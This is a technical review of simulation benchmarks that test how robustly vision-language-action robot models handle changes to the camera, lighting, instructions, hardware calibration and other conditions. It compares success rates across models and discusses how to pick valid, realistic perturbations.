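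## How LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG measure one kind of change at a time

DAERT and Q-DEG develop new tests against each model, so the failure rates they produce are a poor basis for comparing models. A fixed set of perturbations tests every model on the same scenes, so a difference in results can't come from one model getting easier scenes. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), for example, two versions of a model attempted the same 1,506 altered scenes. Among the scenes with a changed camera, the new version passed 71 that the old one failed, and failed 9 that the old one passed.

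A fixed set of changes can't adapt to a particular model's weak spots. Developers can also train for it, which raises the score without necessarily making the robot better at coping with changes the set leaves out.

### How LIBERO-Plus chose its 10,030 scenes

LIBERO-Plus, published in October 2025, starts from 40 LIBERO tasks in four groups of ten. The tasks vary the objects' positions in Spatial, the object to move in Object, and the goal in Goal, while Long contains longer tasks. Each LIBERO-Plus scene changes one of seven things.

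| Kind of change | What changes | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance (up to double), position around the scene, or angle (2 to 10 degrees) | 1,599 |
| Start pose | the arm's joint angles at the start | 1,550 |
| Instruction | a language model adds irrelevant detail, describes objects indirectly or restructures the request | 1,537 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
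| Background | textures of walls and surfaces | 1,076 |
| Image noise | blur, fog or distortion | 1,601 |
| Layout | extra objects, or a moved or turned target | 1,525 |

Some changes alter the task. In one example, "push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes a request to propel a "flat surface used for holding food" toward the area for adjusting the cooking heat. The new wording omits "the front of", so a person might reasonably push the plate onto the burner.

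The developers generated 500 scenes for each combination of suite and kind of change, 14,000 in total. They removed those that all or most of their test models solved, then balanced the rest across subtypes. The first step removed 46 per cent of the background scenes and 43 per cent of the lighting scenes, which should have lowered the scores for these two kinds of change. Yet all ten models scored higher on them in the final set than in the developers' earlier test. Either the earlier test used different scenes, or the balancing removed many hard ones.

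The difficulty levels are based on how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each scene. Level 1 contains the scenes that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on up to level 5, which contains those that none solved. By definition, the four models' average success rate falls from 100 per cent at level 1 to 0 at level 5.

The levels are more informative for other models. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a success rate of 80.4 per cent at level 1, where all four models passed, and 53.3 per cent at level 5, where all four failed. So at least half of the level 5 scenes are solvable, and a newer model can still fail about a fifth of the level 1 scenes.

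### Ten models, seven kinds of change

The table shows success rates in per cent. The "Unchanged" column gives the scores on ordinary LIBERO, and the kinds of change are ordered from lowest to highest average success.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Start pose | Noise | Layout | Instruction | Lighting | Background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
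| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 55.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all suites | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 53.6 |
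| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 39.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 10.9 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| Average | 90.6 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 49.9 |

*LIBERO-Plus* reports that success rates fall from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent "under modest perturbations". UniVLA fell from 95.2 to 1.8 per cent when the camera changed, and π0 fell from 94.2 to 6.0 per cent when the start pose changed. But placing the camera at twice its usual distance is hardly a modest change, and four of the ten models still passed more than half of the camera scenes.

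A camera on the robot's wrist seems to help a lot. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT that have one passed about 56 per cent of the camera scenes, while the version without one passed 10.4 per cent. To see how much the wrist view contributes, the developers replaced the main camera's image with a black frame. Three models still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of their runs. With both images black, they completed almost none. This also helps explain why changes in lighting did little harm to many of the models, since they affect the close-up wrist view less than the main view.

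The average for layout combines two changes with different effects. Adding extra objects barely affected π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target lowered success sharply. LIBERO-Plus concludes that the models have memorised where objects usually are. This is likely because objects in LIBERO start in narrow regions, although a moved object also requires a different reach and sometimes a different grasp.

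### How the developers tested whether models use the instruction

Rewording the instruction reduced success comparatively little, and *LIBERO-Plus* considers three explanations: the models might understand the new wording, pick out a few keywords, or not use the instruction at all. It considers the keyword explanation unlikely because success hardly fell when indirect descriptions replaced the names of objects.

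LIBERO-Plus then gave the models an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Object suite hardly changed, so the model must have inferred the task from the image.

In another experiment, they changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero. The recorded runs show that the models usually did the old task, so the drop was not simply due to trouble grasping the new object. For example, a model told to put the butter in the basket put the alphabet soup there instead. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) repeated this kind of test with other feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes and also found that models tend to do what they learned to do in each scene.

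However, the conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus* that almost all models ignore instructions is too broad, because it doesn't fit the Goal suite. Tasks in that suite share a scene, as *LangForce* (2026) also notes, so models need the instruction to tell which task to do. Rewording it did considerable harm there. OpenVLA-OFT passed 99.0 per cent of the reworded Object scenes but only 53.2 per cent of the reworded Goal scenes, and seven of the ten models did worst in Goal.

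*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the same split more clearly. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still completed 96.2 per cent of runs in the Object suite, 79.0 in Spatial and 69.4 in Long, but only 5.4 in Goal. It is therefore puzzling that *LIBERO-Plus* reports a significant drop only in the Long suite for its empty-instruction test, because a model without an instruction should also fail most Goal tasks.

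A model can even do well on ordinary LIBERO without any language component. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a network of about a million parameters that receives a task number instead of a sentence. It completed about 95 per cent of ordinary LIBERO runs, but networks of this design completed at most 6.5 per cent under LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes.

### Two changes at once

Each LIBERO-Plus scene contains one kind of change, but a robot moved to another room may face a new camera angle and new lighting together. The LIBERO-Plus paper therefore also tests OpenVLA-OFT on every pair of six kinds of change, excluding changes to the instructions, with 2,000 runs per pair.

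Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate in unchanged scenes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. *LIBERO-Plus* measures the interaction as a covariance, which simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, $\Delta$ would be zero and $s_{11}$ would equal $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$. For a new background and a changed camera, that would be

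$$\frac{85.75\% \times 57.3\%}{97.1\%} = 50.6\%.$$

OpenVLA-OFT actually succeeded in 37.7 per cent of these runs.

The same calculation gives a shortfall for all 15 pairs, from about 3 to 13 points. In the developers' own test, 12 of the 15 interactions were statistically significant. The lowest success rate, 19.05 per cent, came from a changed camera combined with a changed start pose. Scores for single changes therefore overstate how robust a model is when several things change together.

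### Training on altered scenes

LIBERO-Plus also tested whether varied training data would help. It replayed the recorded movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in newly altered scenes, kept the runs that succeeded, more than 20,000 in all, and trained the single-network version of OpenVLA-OFT on them.

Its overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, and success with image noise rose from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent. Success with a changed start pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

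How the developers collected the training data explains this difference. A recorded movement still leads to the can if the camera moves, because the can is in the same place, but not if the arm starts somewhere else. The developers therefore had no training examples with changed start poses, and their layout examples contained extra objects but no moved targets.

Better demonstrations may fix the start-pose problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) trained π0.5 on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, then tested it on other tasks. The model's robustness score was 91.7 per cent for changes in the robot's state but 20.8 per cent for changes in camera calibration.

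The camera result in *LIBERO-Plus* warrants some caution because the training and test cameras differed by only 5 degrees. A model can do well on such a test without handling camera changes in general. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on the LIBERO-Plus data similarly raised the score for camera changes from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent, but raised the overall score by only 5.3 points.

According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official LIBERO-Plus rule is to train a model only on ordinary LIBERO and then test it on LIBERO-Plus without any adaptation. Under this rule, the score measures how well the model handles changes it wasn't trained on. The leaderboard separately lists models trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

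### Scores from 2026

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained ABot-M0 on ordinary LIBERO, with Qwen3.5-4B as its vision-language component. The model completed 96.75 per cent of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.03 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus scenes. Its success rate was about 95 per cent with changed lighting and 94 per cent with a changed background, but 65.67 per cent with a changed camera and 60.77 per cent with a changed start pose. Camera and start-pose changes make up 31 per cent of the scenes but 58 per cent of the model's failures.

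Other recent models also do much better than the original ten. The table includes Ma and colleagues' result, figures from *CogACT2* (2026) for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, and the scores that *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) report for their own models.

| Model | Camera | Start pose | Lighting | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 75.8% | 63.3% | 96.5% | 82.2% |
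| MachEmbodied-U0 | 70.2% | 75.7% | 97.6% | 82.5% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |

The first four models still do worst when the camera or start pose changes. But ΔWAM almost always copes with a new start pose, and does worst when the layout changes, scoring 58.4 per cent.

Small differences in the overall score mean little. Each model attempts each scene once, so the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, even if all the runs are independent. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* uses only 15 per cent of the scenes, which widens the margin to about 2 points. Differences in set-up also affect scores. *CogACT2* gives π0.5 an overall score of 84.4 per cent, while the comparison in *ΔWAM* implies 85.7.

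### LIBERO-RIG changes only the robot's set-up

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and objects the same and changed the hardware and its set-up. It varied eleven factors, each at five levels of severity, and ran each model 500 times per condition, for a total of 881,500 runs across nine models. The table shows average success at the middle severity level for the eight models tested on all four suites.

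| Factor | Middle level | Highest level | Visible to a camera? | Success at middle level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera position | 20° around the scene | 50° | yes | 44.8% |
| Main camera angle | 10° | 25° | yes | 59.6% |
| Robot base | 5 cm and 10° | 15 cm and 25° | yes | 69.2% |
| Direction of commands | 10° | 25° | no | 75.2% |
| Main camera's field of view | ±8° | ±18° | yes | 77.7% |
| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | no | 78.6% |
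| Table height | ±4 cm | ±10 cm | yes | 84.6% |
| Size of gripper pads | ±15% | ±25% | only close up | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera mount | 4° and 10 mm | 15° and 30 mm | yes | 89.0% |
| Strength of commands | ±20% | ±50% | no | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported arm pose | 10 mm and 2° | 50 mm and 8° | no | 93.1% |

Across all factors, success fell from 93.2 per cent in the normal set-up to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 per cent at levels 1 to 5. The large drop at level 4 comes partly from the control rate, whose most harmful setting, 5 Hz, is at that level. Only 15.3 per cent of runs at 5 Hz succeeded, while the other ten factors averaged about 64 per cent at level 4.

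The order of the factors depends on the sizes of change that the researchers picked. There is no common scale for comparing a 10-degree camera turn with a 20 per cent increase in command strength. Cui and colleagues don't claim that their levels match drift measured on real robots. A workshop that knows its cameras stay within 5 degrees of their original angle should use the result for that level instead of the average.

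LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-Plus report conflicting results for π0, although both used the same published checkpoint. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 passed 13.8 per cent of the camera scenes and OpenVLA-OFT passed 56.4 per cent. In LIBERO-RIG, the two models were almost equal, at 57.5 and 59.0 per cent for camera position and 70.1 per cent each for camera angle. Even at LIBERO-RIG's most extreme camera position, π0 succeeded in about 36 per cent of runs. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera further away than LIBERO-RIG does, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two teams also ran the model differently.

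To check that a robot could still do the tasks, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the fault cancelled out. For example, if the set-up turned every command 10 degrees to the left, they turned the recorded commands 10 degrees to the right. The replays succeeded about as often as they did in the normal set-up. In about 5 per cent of the camera runs, an object needed for the task never appeared in the altered main camera's view. The researchers list these runs but keep them in the score.

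Cui and colleagues left out one very harmful fault, a delay between command and movement. In a pilot test, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 to 1 per cent. But software that waits for the arm to settle before requesting new commands from the model removes the problem, so the team decided that the test measured the surrounding software more than the model.

The averages are also less precise than the huge number of runs suggests, because the runs cover only 40 tasks. Treating every run as independent puts the middle-level average between 76.5 and 76.9 per cent. When Cui and colleagues accounted for runs of the same task tending to succeed or fail together, the range widened to 74.2 to 78.9 per cent. LIBERO-Plus uses the same 40 tasks, so its scores are also less certain than its 10,030 scenes suggest.

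### Why altered images don't prepare a model for hidden faults

When a camera moves, the model receives a new image but should make the same movement. Training on altered images teaches it exactly that. If $I$ is the normal image, $I'$ the altered one and $a^*$ the correct command, training pushes the model $f$ towards

$$f(I') = f(I) = a^*.$$

Now suppose that the arm carries out every command at an angle $\theta$ to the intended direction, because someone calibrated it badly. The image is still $I$ at first, so the model still outputs $a^*$, but the arm moves by $R(\theta)a^*$, where $R(\theta)$ is a rotation. To reach the right place, the model would have to output

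$$R(-\theta)\,a^*.$$

The same image now requires a different command, and training on altered images can't teach the model which one. With an error of 10 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends about 1.7 cm from its target, and with an error of 25 degrees, it ends about 4.3 cm away. The next image shows the arm in the wrong place, so the model can sometimes correct its course, which is presumably why most runs still succeed at 10 degrees.

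Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, the version that the LIBERO-Plus developers trained on altered scenes. The table shows averages over the five levels.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera position | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Main camera angle | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Main camera's field of view | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera mount | 73.0% | 72.3% |
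| Robot base | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Direction of commands | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

OFT-Plus was better with changes to the main camera, which its training had included. It was no better with misdirected commands or a changed control rate, and training on altered images can't help with these faults because they are hidden. But it also gained nothing when the wrist camera moved and hardly anything when the robot's base moved, although both changes are visible. The comparison shows that the training helped only with the kinds of change it contained, so even visible faults need their own training examples.

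How a model expresses its commands may matter more for calibration errors. Most of the models output a displacement, such as "5 cm forward". X-VLA outputs the gripper's target position, and it succeeded in 96.8 per cent of runs with misdirected commands, compared with 97.6 per cent normally. With a fixed target, the arm can keep correcting itself. For example, a 25-degree error would leave the gripper 4.3 cm from a target that was 10 cm away, and the next attempt would leave it about 1.9 cm away. X-VLA's training data also differs from that of the other models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the type of command is responsible. When the main camera moved, X-VLA succeeded in only 29.5 per cent of runs.

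### What goes wrong at 5 Hz

An unnoticed error in the control rate can cause failures that look like bad planning. At the normal 20 Hz, the arm has time to complete only about 17 per cent of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, and the models have learned to command large movements. At 5 Hz, it completes about 64 per cent. In one example, the same eight commands moved the gripper 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

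Lower rates also leave the model without new images for longer. OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight commands before it receives a new image, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of this delay separately from the effect of having too little time to finish the task. At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT achieved 10 per cent of its normal success rate. Four times as much time raised this to 21 per cent, while a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80 per cent. π0.5, which already receives a new image after every five commands, improved from 50 per cent of its normal success rate to 80 per cent with more time and to 89 per cent with more frequent images.

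Errors in the arm's reported pose had almost no effect, mainly because most of the models barely use that information. NORA and MolmoAct don't receive it. X-VLA does use it, and lost 19.9 points at the highest level. The same errors are much more serious if they also reach the controller that moves the arm. With errors of around 2 cm, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of runs when only the model received the wrong pose and in 47 per cent when the controller did too. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would probably affect both, so the 93.1 per cent in the first table is too high for that case.

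### Unsafe runs that count as successes

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG record only whether the robot completed the task. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately checked whether the robot broke a safety rule. It injected faults into a digital twin, a simulated copy of a robot system, and tested two control networks, ACT and RDT, on six tasks. Some of its eight fault operators change the scene or the instruction, for example by moving an object or reducing its friction. Others interfere during the run by overriding the gripper, delaying one arm, or making one arm release an object before the other has hold of it.

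In 515 valid tests, the robot broke a safety rule 182 times. In 82 of these runs it still completed the task, so an oracle that checks only the goal would have passed them. Another 600 runs with the simulator's usual random changes to the scene produced no recorded violations. The method looks for violations linked to an injected fault, which may partly explain why it recorded none in these runs.

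Some of the successes are also questionable. In one run, Tian and colleagues changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the container in the wrong place, which counted as a safety violation, and later put it on the plate, which counted as a success even though the new instruction asked for the opposite. As with "don't pick the apple", the oracle still checked for the original goal.

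EAST chooses its tests systematically, and in each of five repetitions it covered all 74 combinations of task, network and operator. Random sampling of valid faults covered 59 to 63 of them but found 39 distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour, compared with EAST's 27.

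## What makes a perturbation worth testing

When a robot fails in an altered scene, the alteration may be to blame rather than the model. The failure leaves four questions about the change open:

- **Does the instruction still mean the same?** Suppose the instruction is "put the left cup in the sink", and the tester moves the camera to the other side of the worktop. The cup on the left of the image is now a different cup.
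- **Can the robot still do the task?** A generator that adds random objects might put a large pan in the sink and leave no room for the cup.
- **Would the change occur in use?** Xie and colleagues replace up to 30 per cent of an instruction's characters with lookalikes. A robot that takes spoken requests will never receive such a text.
- **Is its size sensible?** A camera bracket may slip by a degree or two. If it turned by 25 degrees, the owner would notice and fix it, and a turn of a hundredth of a degree would test nothing.

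A change that alters the instruction's meaning or makes the task impossible is not a valid perturbation, and the tester should discard the scene. If the change is improbable or too large, a failure it causes is real, but users may never encounter it.

### What each check lets through

Most test systems check for only one or two of these problems. VLATest, the metamorphic tests and Q-DEG are mainly designed to keep the task possible and its meaning intact. Two newer systems focus more on realism and the size of changes. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) presents LIBERO-CTRL, which ties most of its changes to a physical or measured scale. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes a kind of change only if at least two earlier studies have tested it.

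| Check | System | Main question | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten list of invalid object pairs | VLATest | Can the robot do it? | Objects out of reach, and bad pairs that nobody listed |
| People inspect the most extreme images | VLATest | Can the robot do it? | Light levels that no kitchen has |
| Added objects stand 0.1 m from the target | Metamorphic testing | Can the robot do it the same way? | An object in the arm's path |
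| Automatic repair | Q-DEG | Same meaning? | A target that the arm can't reach or the camera can't see |
| Dropping scenes the model never solves | Q-DEG | Can the robot do it? | Improbable scenes that the model solves at least once |
| Two earlier studies must have tested the factor | VLA-GAUGE | Does it occur in use? | Changes that researchers like to test but users rarely meet |
| A physical scale for each change | LIBERO-CTRL | Sensible size? | Changes in sensible units that are still far too large |
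| A named real-world cause | STRONG-VLA | Does it occur in use? | A real cause at an unrealistic strength |

Valle and colleagues define their relation for objects that are far from the target and don't cross the arm's planned path, but the 0.1 m clearance is tight. A drinks can is about 6.6 cm wide, so if the 0.1 m is measured between the centres of two cans, the gap between them is 3.4 cm, and a gripper finger has to fit into it. VLATest's minimum of 15 cm would leave 8.4 cm.

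Q-DEG's repair step preserves the meaning of the instruction but doesn't ensure that the target stays visible. Zhao and colleagues consider repair unnecessary for changes such as a new background colour, because these don't alter the task. But several LIBERO tasks involve a black bowl, and a black table could make the bowl very hard to see.

STRONG-VLA names a cause for each change, such as a dirty lens, a badly calibrated camera or a speech recogniser that mishears. This is useful because a tester who can't name a cause probably shouldn't run the test. But the cause alone doesn't determine how strong the change should be. Xie and colleagues rate most changes from 0 to 1 by how much of the image or text they corrupt, and a dirty lens rarely hides most of the image.

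### Lighting from one twentieth to twenty times normal

Wang and colleagues accepted this range for VLATest because people could still recognise the images at both ends. This is a reasonable check of whether the task is still possible, because if a person can find the can in the image, the image contains information that a model could in principle use. The check would be stricter if people saw the image at the resolution the model receives.

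Whether a scene is recognisable has no bearing on whether a robot will ever work in such light. The top of the range is 400 times as bright as the bottom. If a worktop normally gets 500 lux, a common level for kitchen work, the range runs from 25 lux, as in a dim hallway, to 10,000 lux, as in daylight outdoors. Real cameras also usually adjust their exposure, so a brighter room changes the image less than it would in a simulator with a fixed exposure.

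LIBERO-CTRL uses a much narrower range, changing light intensity by a factor of at most 1.4 at its mildest level, 2 at the middle level and 4 at the highest. If VLATest drew its brightening factors evenly between 1 and 20, only 16 per cent of the brightened scenes were within LIBERO-CTRL's limit of 4. Drawing them evenly on a logarithmic scale would have raised that share to 46 per cent and would match how photographers measure light, in doublings.

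Lighting changes do less harm over narrower ranges than they did in VLATest, where the retention rate was 61.3 per cent. In LIBERO-CTRL, UniVLA succeeded in 88.8 per cent of runs at the highest lighting level but in only 3.8 per cent at the highest camera level. In VLA-GAUGE, two models kept at least 91.7 per cent of their normal performance on average when diffuse light changed. These models are also newer than those in VLATest, so the narrower ranges may not explain the whole difference.

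VLATest's range therefore works for finding where a model breaks, but is a poor basis for judging its robustness to lighting. Reporting results separately for factors up to 4 and for larger ones would serve both purposes.

### Putting different changes on one scale

A tester needs a common measure of size to compare changes in lighting, camera angle and motor error. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses every change as a percentage of the largest value allowed. Noise of 2.5 per cent in the robot's actions cut π0's success rate to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent made π0 fail completely. The models coped better with similar percentages of noise in their inputs, so Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system.

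Whether a perturbation is worth testing depends on its scale, because the same percentage of noise isn't equally harmful or likely in movements and in images. When the gripper is close to a cup, the correct movements are small, so noise of 5 per cent of the largest possible movement can be much larger than they are. Image noise of 5 per cent may be barely visible. To decide which weakness matters more, a tester would need to know how much noise real motors and cameras produce.

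LIBERO-CTRL divides each change $\Delta p_i$ by a scale $\sigma_i$ for that parameter and combines the results into one number:

$$r = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

The three severity levels are $r$ = 2, 4 and 8. For the camera, $\sigma$ is 3.48 degrees of movement around the scene and 6.4 cm of distance. Moving the camera 11.1 degrees around the scene (3.2 $\sigma$) and 15.4 cm further away (2.4 $\sigma$) gives $r$ = 4, the middle level. For errors in the arm's movements, Sawada and Kasahara set the scales so that the three levels put the gripper about 10, 20 and 40 mm off course when the arm replays fixed commands.

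Perturbations given in millimetres are easier to judge than those given in percentages, because an engineer can measure how far a real arm strays and pick the matching level. They can still be unrealistic, though. The scale for the arm's starting position is based on the spacing between LIBERO's own starting positions, 2.57 cm, and the highest level can move the gripper eight times as far, or 20.6 cm.

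### How VLA-GAUGE chooses its changes

VLA-GAUGE, from October 2026, addresses all four questions. It tests 12 models on 270 new scenes, 45 for each of six abilities, such as spatial reasoning or understanding the instruction. Its designers set four criteria for perturbations:

- **Realism.** The changes should come from sources found in real use, such as sensor noise, a changed environment or motor errors.
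- **Appropriate intensity.** A change should be large enough to have an effect but small enough to keep the task possible and to avoid driving every score to zero.
- **Controlled confounding.** The goal, the required movements and the definition of success should stay the same, so that the change alone explains a drop.
- **Tractable coverage.** The number of combinations has to be affordable, without losing those in which different kinds of change affect each other.

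Xiao and colleagues sort the accepted changes into 11 factors, such as camera or background, and three categories (visual information, spatial structure and control). The factors have 33 adjustable attributes. The designers took the range of each attribute from earlier studies and picked values from it, then put each value through three checks:

1. The change must actually alter the property it is supposed to alter, and people compare the images before and after to confirm visible changes.
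2. The scene must load correctly, and the simulation must remain stable.
3. The instruction, goal, required skill and definition of success must stay the same.

This left 268 values. The first check is simple but rarely done, and it would have shown whether VLATest's lighting changes reached the camera in three of its four tasks. The second check is weaker than it sounds, because a scene can load and run even if no robot could complete the task. Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that large image shifts push useful parts of the scene out of view.

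The realism rule has a similar gap. Two studies may include a factor because it is easy to change in a simulator, or because the second copied the first. Counting studies shows which factors interest researchers, and these may differ from the ones that occur in real kitchens.

To calibrate the size of its perturbations, VLA-GAUGE tries every value in 18 scenes with two reference models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which gives 4,824 altered scenes. It measures the percentage of its normal performance that each model keeps. For each attribute, it then retains the value that does the most harm on average and the value that best separates the two models. This procedure finds effective perturbations but favours intense ones, because it will probably select an extreme value if an attribute's range includes one.

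The values also reflect the weaknesses of two particular models. With the image rotated by 30 degrees, for example, their scores differed by 40.6 points.

### From single changes to combinations

With 11 factors and only one value for each, there are already 2,047 possible combinations. VLA-GAUGE tests 22 candidates in two rounds:

1. It tries all seven combinations of the three categories, using the most harmful factor from each. From these it keeps one combination with a single category, one with two and one with three.
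2. Within each of these, it starts with the least harmful factor of every category and adds the others one at a time, from mild to severe. It stops when both reference models fail completely.

In both rounds it picks the combination with the highest harmonic mean of the two models' losses. If the losses are 100 per cent and 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 55 per cent but the harmonic mean is 18 per cent. The rule therefore favours combinations that cause large losses in both models.

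All 12 models then attempted the 270 scenes with each of the three winning combinations, 50 times per scene. On average, the changes stayed fixed in half of the runs. In the other half, some changes took new values after one third and two thirds of the time limit, as the light might when a cloud passes the window.

| Categories | Factors | Average performance kept | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
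| Control | action noise, start pose | 16.5% | X-VLA, 52.4% |
| Space and control | target size, action noise, image shift, vertical camera change | 8.5% | π0.5, 17.7% |
| All three | target size, background, action noise, image occlusion, light direction, image shift, object colour, image noise | 2.9% | GR00T N1.5, 7.7% |

Xiao and colleagues report that the loss grows as the combinations involve more categories. But the number of factors rises too, from two to four to eight, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The last row also comes close to the problem the intensity criterion was meant to avoid, where nearly every model scores zero and the scores differ very little.

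X-VLA's results are more informative. It was the best model with control errors alone but kept only 3.5 and 0.9 per cent of its performance with the other two combinations, so a developer who tested only control errors would have picked it as the most robust model.

### What only a combination reveals

A low score under combined changes doesn't by itself show that the changes interact. In VLA-GAUGE's tests of single changes, the two reference models kept on average 68.1 per cent of their performance with the most harmful target size, 30.4 per cent with the most harmful action noise and 64.2 per cent with the largest image shift. If the effects were independent, all three together would leave

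$$0.681 \times 0.304 \times 0.642 = 13.3\%.$$

With these three and a vertical camera change combined, the two models kept 17.7 and 13.4 per cent. The results of the single tests come close to predicting this, though the comparison is rough because the sets of scenes differ and the combination may use milder values.

LIBERO-CTRL was designed to detect interactions between perturbations. It runs the same 400 scenes with each of six changes alone (camera, lighting, start pose, image quality, arm errors and wording), then with all six together at the same settings. At the mildest level, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the combined scenes, but in 39 of those it had passed all six single tests. Testing only single changes would therefore have missed three quarters of the failures.

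A model can also pass a combined scene after failing one of its single tests. At the middle level, OpenVLA-OFT passed 55 combined scenes after failing at least one single test, and failed 54 after passing all six. These nearly cancel in the totals, so the single tests appear to predict the combined result, even though they were wrong about more than a quarter of the scenes. Some errors may offset each other, or the model may be so close to failure in these scenes that any small difference decides the outcome.

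For models with a random step, chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each run, whatever the tester changes. It would pass all six single tests in 73.5 per cent of scenes, and about 29 per cent of scenes would switch between passing and failing by chance. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of three such models and got similar rates, but chance would also produce similar rates each time. Running each unchanged scene seven times would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

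Luck can't explain all of the unexpected results, partly because OpenVLA-OFT has no random step. Luck should also produce far more unexpected passes than unexpected failures, because a scene has six chances to fail a single test and only one to fail the combined test. But VLA-JEPA had about twice as many unexpected failures as unexpected passes at the middle level.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues test models at five levels, each adding a change to the previous ones: slightly moved objects, larger moves, rearranged scenes, new objects and new wording. The average success rate of five models fell from 39.4 per cent at the first level to 29.6, 17.0, 11.5 and 8.2 per cent at the next four. The last drop removed 28 per cent of the remaining successes, slightly more than the 25 per cent lost between the first two levels, although the paper describes this drop of about 3 points as modest.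 When changes accumulate, the drop in points depends on the success rate before each new change, so proportions are the fairer comparison.

### How to prove that a scene is solvable

One success proves that a scene can be solved, unless it was a fluke, such as a cup bouncing into the sink. A failure is only weak evidence that the scene can't be solved, because the next attempt or another robot controller might succeed. Three kinds of controller can be used to look for a success.

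A **scripted planner** calculates a path from the objects' exact positions, which it reads from the simulator. Wang and colleagues suggested using a conventional controller to solve test scenes and provide training data, and VLAMotor later did something similar. The planner can check thousands of scenes overnight. But it would succeed even in complete darkness, so its success shows that the arm can do the task, not that the camera images contain enough information to do it. LIBERO-RIG's replays of human demonstrations have the same limit.

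A **human operator** can prove both, if the operator sees only what the model sees. Someone wearing a virtual reality headset or looking at the scene from a convenient angle has an advantage over the model. People are also slow, so it makes sense to give them only the scenes that other methods haven't solved. Their completion times are useful for setting the robot's time limit. LIBERO-X allows 1.1 times the average human time and found that success levelled off beyond 1.3 times. A robot that fails under a much tighter limit may only have run out of time.

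If another VLA model succeeds from the same images, that also proves both points, and the runs needed to check this may already exist. The weakness of this check is that models often share training data and therefore fail in the same cases.

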